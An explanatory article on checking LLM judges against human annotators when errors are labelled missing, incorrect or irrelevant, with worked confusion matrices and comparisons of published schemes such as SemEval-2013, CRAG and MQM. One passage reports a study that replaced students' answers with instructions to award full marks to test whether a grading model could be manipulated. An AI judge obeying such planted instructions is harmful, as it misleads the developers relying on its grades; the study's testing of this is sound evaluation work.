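# Measuring LLM judges against human annotators when errors are labelled missing, incorrect or irrelevant

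## What does it mean to check an LLM judge against human error labels?

An LLM judge, also commonly called an "autograder", is a large language model prompted to grade or label text, usually text written by another AI system. To assess a question-answering system, a developer can give the judge each question, the system's answer and grading instructions (a rubric), and collect a label for every answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "LLM-as-a-judge" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to mean using language models instead of people as graders.

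An LLM judge's labels are only useful if they resemble those that careful people would have given. Developers therefore test a judge on a sample that people have also labelled, and count how often the two sets of labels match. This count is simple when the only labels are "right" and "wrong", but harder and more informative when the labels distinguish between missing required content, incorrect content and irrelevant content.

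### Why models replace human graders

Human grading is slow and expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an estimated 200 person-hours to label roughly 5,000 comments that five language models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Developers have to label more text for each new model they consider. Simple software checks, such as searching an answer for an expected phrase, cost almost nothing but reject good answers that use other words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes model graders as a middle option that can handle free-form text in large quantities but costs more than code, gives output that varies from run to run, and needs calibration against human graders.

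In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with graders who had no expertise in the subject, using experts' grades as the standard. The judge matched or beat the nonexperts while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. But the nonexperts were few, with three administrative assistants grading 47 essays and three research assistants grading 48 biology answers, and the judge's advantage was statistically significant only on the essays. Dev and colleagues still urge developers to validate a judge against experts in the field before using it.

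To validate a judge, the developer first draws a sample of outputs, which annotators label from written definitions. The judge then labels the same outputs without seeing the annotators' labels, and the developer cross-tabulates the two sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for a representative sample, one that resembles the material the judge will later grade. It also asks evaluators to adjust prompts and other settings on data they don't use for the final figures. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 200 human labels, and then reports agreement on the same 200, has measured only how well the prompt fits those items.

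### Missing, incorrect and irrelevant

Suppose someone asks a system when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and which astronauts walked on the surface. The system answers, "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968. Neil Armstrong walked on the surface. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres from Earth." The year is incorrect, since the landing was in 1969. Buzz Aldrin's name is missing. The distance is true but irrelevant, because the question didn't ask for it.

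A grader with only two labels would mark this answer wrong, and the developer would learn very little from that. The false year is a reason to check the system's facts against a source. The system may have left out Aldrin because it never retrieved the passage that named him, or because it stopped too early. The remark about distance suggests that the system pads its answers or loses track of the question. A developer who responds to all three errors by telling the system to write more will probably get more padding.

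Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, found the same distinctions when scientists examined a system's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. One answer about how a team had tested its microphones correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration settings, and the experts considered the description misleading without them. Another answer gave one method's results as differing by less than 2% from one set of figures and by as much as 16% from experiment, whereas the paper gave differences of 1% to 14%. A third scientist asked how a type of lens-like component is made and got a description of its properties and uses. The scientist said that most of it was true, "but none of it is how they're made".

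Martin-Boyle and colleagues use such cases to argue for keeping incorrectness and incompleteness separate. An answer can have either problem or both, and each needs a different fix. Incorrect content calls for auditing citations and checking numbers and equations, while incomplete content calls for better extraction from the source or prompts that draw out more detail.

Sorting answers by type of error predates LLM judges. In *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) wanted tutoring software to sort students' answers this way so that it could choose how to respond. A student whose answer is correct but incomplete should be told so and encouraged to fill the gaps. A student who contradicts the reference answer needs to change something, and one whose answer is off topic needs to be directed back to the relevant concepts. Software that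 confuses these types gives bad advice even when it correctly marks an answer as inadequate.

### Units, labels and the confusion matrix

Before anyone can count agreement, they have to choose the unit that receives a label. It may be a whole answer, a single fact, a point that the answer was required to make, or a marked stretch of text. If the unit is the whole answer and each unit can have only one label, the annotator has to choose one error label for the Apollo answer even though all three apply. If each point is a unit, the same answer has four units: the year (incorrect), Armstrong (correct), Aldrin (missing) and the distance (irrelevant).

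The human label is the label that annotators gave a unit or agreed on together, and it serves as the standard for the judge. A label's prevalence is the share of units that carry it, and the prevalences of all the human labels make up the label distribution. Distributions differ considerably between collections. In the two sets of student answers that Dzikovska and colleagues assembled, irrelevant answers made up 3% of one and 22% of the other.

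From here on, we use an invented example in which people have labelled 1,000 units: 800 correct, 100 missing, 60 irrelevant and 40 incorrect. Two LLM judges, A and B, have labelled the same units. Each judge's results go in a confusion matrix, a table that counts the units with each combination of human and judge label. The rows are the human labels and the columns are the judge's labels.

Judge A:

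| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: missing | Judge: irrelevant | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 768 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 800 |
| Missing | 60 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 24 | 0 | 33 | 3 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 874 | 54 | 47 | 25 | 1,000 |

Judge B:

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: missing | Judge: irrelevant | Judge: incorrect | Total |
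|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 704 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 800 |
| Missing | 40 | 54 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 18 | 2 | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 768 | 106 | 65 | 61 | 1,000 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right counts the agreements, and each other cell counts one kind of disagreement. The 22 in Judge A's bottom row are units that people labelled incorrect and the judge accepted. The 4 further along that row are also units people labelled incorrect, but the judge flagged them with the wrong error label. A developer who reads every flagged unit will see those 4 but will probably never look at the 22.

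### Accuracy, recall and precision

Accuracy is the share of all units on which the judge and the human annotators agree, calculated as the sum of the diagonal divided by the total. For Judge A that is (768 + 36 + 33 + 12) / 1,000, or 84.9%. For Judge B it is (704 + 54 + 36 + 30) / 1,000, or 82.4%.

Recall is calculated along a row, as the share of units with a given human label that the judge gave the same label. People labelled 40 units "incorrect". Judge A gave that label to 12 of them, a recall of 30%, and Judge B to 30 of them, a recall of 75%.

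Precision is calculated down a column. For each label, it is the share of units given that label by the judge that people labelled the same way. Judge A labelled 25 units "incorrect" and people agreed on 12, so its precision on that label is 48%. Judge B labelled 61 units "incorrect" and people agreed on 30, so its precision is 49.2%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free units that the judge flags as an error of any kind. Out of 800 error-free units, Judge A flags 32 (4%) and Judge B flags 96 (12%).

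| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Recall: correct | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Recall: missing | 36.0% | 54.0% |
| Recall: irrelevant | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Recall: incorrect | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Precision: correct | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Precision: missing | 66.7% | 50.9% |
| Precision: irrelevant | 70.2% | 55.4% |
| Precision: incorrect | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.0% | 12.0% |

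### The judge with the higher accuracy finds fewer errors

Judge A has higher accuracy than Judge B but lower recall on all three kinds of error. On incorrect content, where a mistake is likely to do the most harm, its recall is less than half of Judge B's. Judge A is more accurate overall because it matches the human labels on 64 more of the correct units, while Judge B matches them on only 39 more of the faulty ones. A judge that labelled every unit "correct" would find no errors and still reach 80% accuracy, less than five percentage points below Judge A.

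Whether Judge B is the better choice depends on how harmful an overlooked error is. Judge B flags 232 units, 96 of which are fine, while Judge A flags 126, 32 of which are fine. Someone who reads every flagged unit would therefore read 106 more units with Judge B and find 42 more real errors.

Real judges show the same pattern. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge whether comments on student programs were valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the comments that people considered valid, but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those two rates would still agree with people about 91% of the time, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. With the same share of invalid comments, its accuracy would be near 82%, which would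 rank it below models that caught half as many invalid comments.

Judges can also be stricter than human annotators. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 paper on legal question answering, includes a small confusion matrix for a judge of GPT-4o's answers. The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of answers, close to the 91% above, but nearly all the disagreement came from the judge's strictness. It rejected 10.8% of all answers against the human verdict and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Some of the answers it marked incorrect were consistent with the facts but underspecified. A "missing" label could have shown a developer whether the judge was inventing errors or marking real gaps as incorrect because it had no other label for them.

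Accuracy cannot separate a lenient judge from a strict one, because a missed error and a false alarm lower it equally. Partly for this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, ask researchers to publish the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall, beside any single figure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, distinguishes the question of whether a judge ranks outputs as a person would from the question of what it misses. Studies of LLM judges have mostly answered the first. Other summary figures fix some of the weaknesses of plain accuracy. For example, balanced accuracy gives every label equal weight, and Cohen's kappa discounts agreement expected by chance.

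Papers often report agreement figures without the information needed to interpret them. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 recent papers on LLM judges and evaluators and found that authors rarely state the choices behind these figures, such as how they treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals to give a verdict. They classified eleven of the papers as mainly about graded scores, seven as about choices between two outputs, three as about yes-or-no verdicts and two as about panels of judges. Only one was classified under labels with several categories, the group that would include a scheme of missing, incorrect and irrelevant.

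The unstated choices can change the result considerably. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 items on which both the human and the judge may answer that a criterion is met, that it is unmet, or that they cannot tell. The same judgments give an accuracy of 71.4% if the analyst drops every item on which either side could not tell, leaving 70 items, 70.0% if "cannot tell" counts as "unmet", and 60.0% if it is kept as a third label. In the running example, neither judge may decline to answer, and each of the 1,000 units counts once.

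## What do missing, incorrect and irrelevant mean in the schemes in use?

Published schemes use "missing", "incorrect" and "irrelevant" differently. When a system replies "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, one scheme labels the reply "missing", another labels it "non-domain", and a third gives it the same label as a false answer. So two studies can both report how well a judge finds missing content but measure different abilities.

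### The SemEval-2013 labels for student answers

The scheme closest to these three labels comes from work on tutoring software. Dzikovska and colleagues defined five labels in 2012, and a year later research teams competed to assign them automatically in a shared task, the subject of *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013). Each label compares a student's answer with a reference answer from an expert:

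- Correct: the student's answer is correct.
- Partially correct incomplete: the answer has some correct content and contradicts nothing in the reference answer, but parts are missing.
- Contradictory: the answer contradicts some part of the reference answer.
- Irrelevant: the answer has content from the subject but does not answer the question.
- Non-domain: the answer has no content from the subject, as with a request for help or "I don't know".

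One question in the data asks how pupils separated salt from water, and the reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt. "The water dried up" counts as correct. An answer about leaving a little water in a cup overnight was labelled "partially correct incomplete", and one about mixing the crushed rock with water was labelled "irrelevant". That last answer is about the right experiment and may well be true, but it describes the wrong step.

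The data came from two collections that were labelled differently. In Beetle, a set of undergraduates' exchanges with an electronics tutoring program, annotators chose a category for each answer. In SciEntsBank, a set of schoolchildren's answers to science questions, earlier annotators had split each reference answer into facets, small pieces that each link two key terms, and recorded whether the pupil understood, contradicted or failed to address each facet. Dzikovska and colleagues derived each answer's label from these records. They labelled an answer contradictory if it contradicted any facet. Otherwise, they labelled it correct if it had all the expected facets, incomplete if it had some, and irrelevant if it had none.

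In SciEntsBank, an answer is therefore "irrelevant" if it contradicts nothing and contains none of the expected content. Such an answer could equally be labelled as missing all of its required content. This may partly explain why irrelevant answers are so much more common in SciEntsBank than in Beetle, though the students and the questions also differed.

Teams in the shared task could also use three labels or two (Dzikovska, 2013, *Call for Participation*). The three-label version keeps "correct" and "contradictory" and adds "incorrect", which combines the incomplete, irrelevant and non-domain answers, according to nkazi's *SciEntsBank*, a description of the dataset on the Hugging Face website. The training set has 2,462 answers labelled "incorrect", of which 1,324 are incomplete, 1,115 irrelevant and 23 non-domain. None of them contradicts the reference answer. False statements are labelled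 "contradictory" instead, so readers will naturally misinterpret a judge's high recall on "incorrect" as success at finding them.

These definitions can lead a judge to mislabel answers. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on the three-label version. GPT-4 identified 58.1% of the contradictory answers in SciEntsBank but only 19.9% of those in Beetle, where it labelled many of the others "incorrect". Kortemeyer's prompt reserved "contradictory" for answers that explicitly contradict the reference answer. But in Beetle, Dzikovska and colleagues had used "contradictory" for every answer that was completely wrong or mixed right and wrong content. A student can be wrong without explicitly contradicting the reference answer, so some of the low recall probably comes from the wording of the prompt. A newer judge with the same prompt would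 face the same mismatch.

### "Missing" as a refusal to answer

Benchmarks for question-answering systems often use "missing" in another sense. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions with reference answers, for testing systems that look up documents or databases before they reply. Human graders give each reply one of four labels. A "perfect" reply answers the question correctly with no invented content, and an "acceptable" one is useful despite minor errors. "Missing" covers replies such as "I don't know", system errors such as an empty reply, and requests to clarify the question. "Incorrect" covers replies with wrong or irrelevant information.

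A perfect answer scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. When LLM judges do the grading, perfect and acceptable merge into "accurate", which scores 1. Yang and colleagues call the average score over all questions truthfulness. It favours a system that declines to answer over one that guesses. Without access to documents, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of questions accurately and 13.5% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 53%, so its truthfulness was 33.5 − 13.5 = 20%. Llama 3 70B answered almost as many accurately (32.3%) but got 28.9% wrong, so its truthfulness was only 3.4%. When GPT-4 Turbo could use web pages and a database, its accuracy rose to 43.6%, but its errors rose to 30.1% and its truthfulness fell to about 13%.

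The judges in CRAG agreed closely with people. Average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) across the labels was 94.7% for ChatGPT and 98.9% for Llama 3. These results are weak evidence that a judge can find gaps in an answer, because a grader can usually recognise a refusal from its wording without working out what the answer should have contained.

CRAG has no label for partial answers. About 9% of its questions ask for a set of things, such as the continents in the southern hemisphere, and a system may name only some of them. The grader must then decide whether the reply is still useful or counts as wrong, and this can change the score a lot. Suppose we applied the automatic scoring to the human labels in the running example, which has 800 correct, 100 missing, 60 irrelevant and 40 incorrect units. If the 100 missing units were refusals, the score would be (800 − 60 − 40) /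 1,000 = 0.70. As partial answers, they would give a score of 0.80 if all were graded accurate and 0.60 if all were graded incorrect.

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) has 330 questions about 33 companies' climate and sustainability reports, and grades a system's answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. "Incomplete" means that an answer is on the right track but lacks key details. "Incorrect" means factually wrong or off topic, so, as in CRAG, false and irrelevant answers get the same label. Combining them can make a judge look better than it is. In the running example, it would raise Judge A's recall on "incorrect" from 30% to 52%.

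In *RUMBA*, a test of how well chatbots remember long conversations, Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) gave their judges four labels: incorrect or missing, incomplete, matching the reference answer, and matching it with extra details that neither the question nor the reference supports. They added the last label because systems often gave the right answer along with details that a grader could check only by going back to the conversation. For the final score, the first two labels count as wrong and the other two as right, so an answer that matches the reference passes whether its extra details are true, false or irrelevant.

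### Omission, addition and commission

Translators and clinicians have their own terms for similar errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for translation, annotators mark the faulty span, choose a category and grade the error's severity. An omission leaves out content from the source text, an addition includes content that the source lacks, and a mistranslation gives the source's content wrongly. Addition is the closest of these to "irrelevant", but a helpful and accurate explanation of a foreign custom still counts as an addition if the translator added it, because annotators judge the translation against the source text rather than the reader's needs.

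Schemes for clinical notes usually divide errors into omissions, which leave out something the note should record, and commissions, which add a falsehood or alter a fact. A true but useless detail, such as a patient's remark about the traffic, fits neither category. Some researchers split omission further. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model to check answers to clinical tasks for hallucination, omission and incompleteness. Other schemes would label both of the last two as missing.

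| Scheme | Missing | Incorrect | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Required content absent | Content present and wrong | Content present, with no bearing on the task |
| SemEval-2013, five labels, Dzikovska and colleagues | "Partially correct incomplete" | "Contradictory" | "Irrelevant": subject content that does not answer the question |
| SemEval-2013, three labels, nkazi | Part of "incorrect" | "Contradictory" | Part of "incorrect" |
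| CRAG, Yang and colleagues | "Missing": a refusal, a system error or a request for clarification | "Incorrect": wrong or irrelevant | Part of "incorrect" |
| Climate Finance Bench, Mankour and colleagues | "Incomplete": key details absent | "Incorrect": factually wrong or off topic | Part of "incorrect" |
| RUMBA, Shevtsova and colleagues | "Incomplete", or "incorrect or missing" if there is no answer | "Incorrect or missing" | No label; unsupported extras count as right |
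| MQM | Omission | Mistranslation | Addition is the nearest category |
| Clinical notes | Omission | Commission | No category |

None of the published schemes in the table has exactly the three labels missing, incorrect and irrelevant. They differ most over irrelevant content, which is a separate error in one scheme, a kind of incorrectness in several and not an error in another. The scientists' error schema from Martin-Boyle and colleagues lists "superfluous content" under incorrect answers, even when the content is true. Eight of the ten scientists who tested the schema complained of superfluous content before they had seen its categories.

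### Agreement falls as the labels get finer

Choosing the most detailed scheme available has a drawback, because judges agree with people less often when they have more labels to choose from. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5-72B, a model with publicly available weights, to grade SciEntsBank answers. The prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the grading guidelines. The judge's accuracy was 76% with two labels and 57% with five. Some fall is unsurprising, since more labels give more ways to disagree, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

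The judge's most common error was confusing "correct" with "partially correct", in both directions. It also often graded irrelevant answers as partially correct, seemingly because they contained material from the right subject, like the pupil's account of mixing rock with water. It was much better at handling text that made no attempt at an answer. When Deng and colleagues replaced pupils' answers with fixed phrases such as "Solution", or with instructions to award full marks, the judge labelled over 90% of the replacements non-domain, contradictory or irrelevant. A developer who tests a judge on obvious nonsense will therefore overestimate how well it recognises irrelevant answers.

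Running the judge repeatedly helped only a little. Deng and colleagues ran it ten times on each answer and left the answer to a human if too few runs agreed. With two labels, raising the required level of agreement increased accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, and the judge still graded 85.6% of the answers. With five labels, accuracy increased from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the judge graded only 54% of the answers.

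Mankour and colleagues published enough detail to show where such disagreements lie. They compared three judges with human graders and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for which they reported a "soft match" of 83.9% and a "hard match" of 68.7%. They defined these terms loosely, but their confusion matrix makes the meaning clear:

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect | Total |
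|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 36 | 18 | 174 |
| Incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 | 63 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 | 93 |
| Total | 138 | 66 | 126 | 330 |

A hard match requires the judge and the human annotators to choose the same one of three labels, which gives 120 + 24 + 83 = 227 answers. A soft match treats "correct" and "incomplete" as one label, so it adds the 36 correct answers that the judge called incomplete and the 14 incomplete answers that it called correct, for a total of 277.

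Soft match doesn't measure whether a judge can tell a complete answer from an incomplete one, so it can favour a different judge than hard match does. A judge built on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a soft match on 280 answers, slightly more than Claude, but a hard match on only 179, far fewer than Claude. The two terms also mean different things in different papers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which compares marked spans, a soft match means that two annotators' spans overlap, and a hard match means that they also have the same error type.

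"Incomplete" was by far the hardest label for Claude. It matched the human graders on 83 of the 93 answers they labelled incorrect, but on only 24 of the 63 they labelled incomplete. Either Claude or the graders chose "incomplete" in 81 of the 103 disagreements. Claude labelled 66 answers incomplete, close to the graders' 63, so a developer who compared only these totals would think that Claude and the graders agreed almost perfectly.

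Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was stricter than people. It marked down 54 answers that people considered correct and passed 18 that they considered incomplete or incorrect. Mankour and colleagues consider this bias desirable in a benchmark because it keeps a system's score from being too high. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know what to repair, because the judge labelled 25 of the 63 incomplete answers as incorrect.

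### Scores and the direction of errors

Some developers ask the judge for a score instead of a label. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score 996 SciEntsBank answers. Each model rated every answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities: coverage of the required concepts, accuracy of the relations between them, completeness of the reasoning, absence of contradiction, and relevance to the subject. Zhao and Li then averaged the five ratings and compared the averages across the SemEval labels.

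Averaged over the three models, correct answers scored 3.08, incomplete ones 2.48, irrelevant ones 1.57, contradictory ones 1.27 and non-domain ones 0.72. The order is sensible, and the scores separate right from wrong fairly well. With a pass mark of 3, GPT's scores agreed with the official two-label grades on 84.5% of answers. But irrelevant and contradictory answers scored close together. GPT's averages for them were 1.55 and 1.48, a gap of 0.07 points, which is smaller than the average change of 0.24 points when GPT scored the same answer again. A teacher who sees a GPT score of about 1.5 can tell that something is badly wrong, but can hardly tell whether the pupil believes something false or has answered a different question.

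Averaging causes much of this loss. An irrelevant answer that contradicts nothing but loses points on coverage can get the same average as a contradictory answer that mentions all the right concepts but loses points on accuracy. The five separate ratings might still distinguish them. Deng and colleagues point out that the five SemEval labels are categories with no natural order, so correlation is not a valid way to compare a judge's labels with people's.

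The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Shevtsova and colleagues used POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, on the Russian version of their benchmark and DeepSeek-R1 on the English version. Each version had 1,543 questions. A linguist reviewed the cases where a judge's label differed from the human one, 77 for POLLUX (5.0%) and 96 for DeepSeek-R1 (6.2%). The error rates are close, but the two judges made largely different kinds of errors.

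| Errors by effect on the final right-or-wrong score | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer marked wrong | 37 | 11 |
| Bad answer marked right | 21 | 36 |
| No effect | 19 | 49 |
| Total | 77 | 96 |

POLLUX was too strict and typically erred by calling a correct answer incomplete (19 cases). DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient and marked 21 wrong answers as correct. Its most frequent error was calling a wrong answer incomplete (30 cases). That error doesn't affect the final score, since both labels count as wrong, but a developer who used the labels to choose a fix would try to get longer answers from a system that was giving false ones.

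POLLUX gave the label for unsupported extras to 19 wrong answers and DeepSeek-R1 gave it to 11, so all 30 passed. Most errors, 50 for POLLUX and 87 for DeepSeek-R1, came from misjudging whether the answer kept the key meaning of the reference answer. Each judge worked in only one language, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the language.

### Answers with more than one error

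If a clinical note records an aspirin allergy when the patient is actually allergic to penicillin, it contains a false statement and leaves out a true one. When each unit can carry only one label, annotators need a rule for choosing between the two errors. In SciEntsBank, contradiction takes precedence. Dzikovska and colleagues knew that an answer could be partly correct and partly contradictory, but they found such answers rare in their data and labelled them all "contradictory".

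Under the SciEntsBank rule, the Apollo answer from the previous section is labelled contradictory because its year is wrong, and the label does not record the missing name or the irrelevant remark. A judge can therefore match the human label by detecting only the wrong year, but disagree with it after detecting all three errors if its prompt gives priority to missing content.

The annotators and the judge therefore need the same rule, and the judge's prompt has to include it. The three definitions in Climate Finance Bench don't specify which label to give an answer that lacks key details and also has a wrong figure. The annotators and the judge disagreed over whether 31 of the 330 answers were "incomplete" or "incorrect", and some of these answers may have both faults, though the matrix alone doesn't show how many.

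In the running example, incorrect takes precedence over missing, and missing over irrelevant. Judge A confused missing with incorrect on 4 units and Judge B on 5. Even if all of those units had both faults and the judges had just applied a different order of precedence, correcting for this would raise accuracy only slightly, to 85.3% for Judge A and 82.9% for Judge B.

The alternative is to allow several labels per unit. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every category that fitted. One system's answer described the testing of a microphone array but left out the most important test, and the expert coded it as both incomplete and wrong about the sequence of events. A model developer coding the same answer noted only the missing detail. With a single label per answer, the two would have appeared to agree.

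A judge can do the same by answering a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of error, as in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. A judge that flags only the wrong year in the Apollo answer would then get one error label right and miss two. The developer gets a separate confusion matrix for each label, and the error counts can add up to more than the number of faulty answers. This makes more work for the annotators, who have to make three decisions about every unit. A developer can also choose units small enough that they rarely contain more than one error, such as the facets in SciEntsBank.

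## How are missing and irrelevant content counted?

Annotators can't underline a missing fact in an answer as they can a false statement, so someone has to decide what the answer should have contained before anyone can count what is missing. Annotators can underline irrelevant content, but researchers disagree about whether to count it as an error, leave it out of the count or credit it as a true statement. These choices can change a judge's measured agreement with people by several percentage points, even if every label stays the same.

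### Checking an answer against a list

The most direct way to count missing content is to list the facts or points that a complete answer needs. An annotator and the judge each mark every point as present or absent. For the Apollo question, the list would have three points: the landing took place in July 1969, Neil Armstrong walked on the surface, and Buzz Aldrin did too. The answer from the first section covers only the second point.

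*LongRecall* (2025) gives the general formula:

recall of an answer = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

The Apollo answer's recall is 1/3. The recall in our tables measures the judge, not the answer. When a judge correctly marks Aldrin as a missing unit, the judge's recall rises but the answer's recall stays at 1/3.

Deciding whether an answer covers a fact can be hard because several statements may cover it together. An answer might say that Armstrong and the lunar module pilot walked on the Moon, and mention elsewhere that Aldrin was the lunar module pilot. A judge that compares each sentence separately with the list of facts would mark Aldrin's walk on the Moon as missing. Checking every combination of statements soon becomes impractical, since ten statements have 1,023 combinations and each further statement roughly doubles the number.

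A list fixes the number of units before grading starts, so the points that people and the judge both mark as present can be counted as agreed non-errors. A developer needs that count to calculate accuracy and a false-alarm rate.

Some questions are hard to grade against a list of facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names enough dishes, but no particular dish is required, so two good answers may have none in common. A list can also miss errors in order. An account of how an everyday object reached its modern form can include every stage and still be wrong because the stages are out of sequence. A plain list also treats a trivial omission like a central one, which is why *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights each reference fact by relevance and salience.

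Missing content also needs a different denominator from the other errors, because a system can only omit required points, while irrelevant and incorrect content can only occur in what it wrote. Of the 1,000 units in the running example, the 100 missing units were not written and the 60 irrelevant units were not required. If every other unit was both required and written, there were 940 required points and 900 written statements. The systems then omitted 100/940 = 10.6% of the required points, while 60/900 = 6.7% of their statements were irrelevant and 40/900 = 4.4% were incorrect. Dividing every count by 1,000 gives similar figures here, but the difference grows when systems omit or add a lot.

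### Marking omissions in the source or the output

When a text has to reproduce another, as a translation does, the source can replace the list. Annotators mark the source passage that the translation leaves out. The mark has a position and a length, so a judge can be tested on whether it marks the same passage.

In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators highlight errors only in the translation and use a "missing" tag for omissions. Kocmi and colleagues avoided marks on the source so that the method would also work for translated audio and video. In one of their examples, a German translation drops the label identifying the speaker, and the annotator adds the tag and scores the translation 86 out of 100. The tag is the same whether the translation omits a name or a paragraph.

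In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translations into Chinese languages, annotators type the missing content into a corrected copy of the translation and highlight it. This records what is missing and how long it is. But two annotators may word the same addition differently or put it in different places, so a program that compares positions could treat one omission as two.

The simplest option is to give the whole answer one label. This requires no list of expected points or source text, but an answer that lacks one point out of ten gets the same label as an answer that lacks nine. Agreement on the label can also be accidental. If an annotator labels an answer "missing" because it omits Aldrin, and the judge does so because it overlooked the date in the answer, the confusion matrix still counts this as agreement.

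Scoring can also ignore omissions that annotators have marked. In 2025 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a shared task for systems that mark errors in translations. Google entered a model called GemSpanEval, which quotes a stretch of the source text when it finds an omission. But Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) note in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that the task's span scoring does not use errors marked on the source, such as omissions, so a system would not lose points for missing them.

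Leaving omissions out of a comparison can hide a large weakness. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) scored them, using human annotations from 2023. On mistranslations, human annotators matched each other with an F1 of 0.37, and four language models matched the annotators with F1 between 0.32 and 0.37. On omissions, the human figure was almost the same, 0.36, but the models scored only 0.06 to 0.30. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, equalled people on mistranslations but reached only 0.14 on omissions.

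If we remove every unit in the running example that either people or the judge labelled missing, Judge A's accuracy rises from 84.9% to 92.2% (it agrees with people on 813 of the remaining 882 units), and Judge B's rises from 82.4% to 90.8%. The removal eliminates all 60 cases of Judge A's most common error, which was accepting an answer that lacked a required point.

### Matching marked spans

For content that is present, annotators and judges can mark the faulty span of text. A program then matches the judge's spans to the human spans. A match is a true positive, an unmatched judge span is a false positive, and an unmatched human span is a false negative.

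Suppose a hotel advertisement mentions a "rooftop pool". An annotator marks these words as incorrect, while the judge marks "the rooftop pool" as impossible to check. Soft matching counts this as agreement because the spans overlap. Hard matching does not, because the error types differ, and it counts the disagreement twice, as a false positive and a false negative.

*Real-World Summarization* compares the two rules on short hotel advertisements that a language model wrote from longer descriptions. Two groups of crowd workers, Human A and Human B, marked text that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 marked the same advertisements. The figures below use Human A as the reference.

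| Descriptions | Compared with Human A | Spans marked | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (Human A marked 176 spans) | Human B | 154 | 0.199 | 0.340 |
| | Gemma 3 | 85 | 0.069 | 0.157 |
| | GPT-4o | 258 | 0.092 | 0.192 |
| Shorter (Human A marked 144 spans) | Human B | 161 | 0.106 | 0.284 |
| | Gemma 3 | 93 | 0.074 | 0.197 |
| | GPT-4o | 298 | 0.147 | 0.270 |

On the longer descriptions, requiring the same error type reduced agreement between the two groups of annotators by about two fifths, and the models' agreement with Human A by more than half. The models therefore had trouble identifying the type of an error even when they located it correctly. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o was slightly behind Human B under soft matching but ahead under hard matching. It marked about twice as many spans as either group of annotators, which gave it a soft recall of 0.425 but a precision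 of only 0.198. The two groups also had low agreement with each other, so neither is a firm standard.

The scheme in *Real-World Summarization* has no label for missing content. That is reasonable for an advertisement meant to mention only one or two attractions, but the same scheme would give a perfect score to a summary that left out the most important point.

"Overlap" also needs a definition. On the longer descriptions, Human B marked fewer spans than Human A but had a soft recall of 0.382 and a precision of 0.307. If each span could match at most one other and all spans counted equally, precision would be higher than recall. The calculation must therefore give more weight to longer spans or let one span match several.

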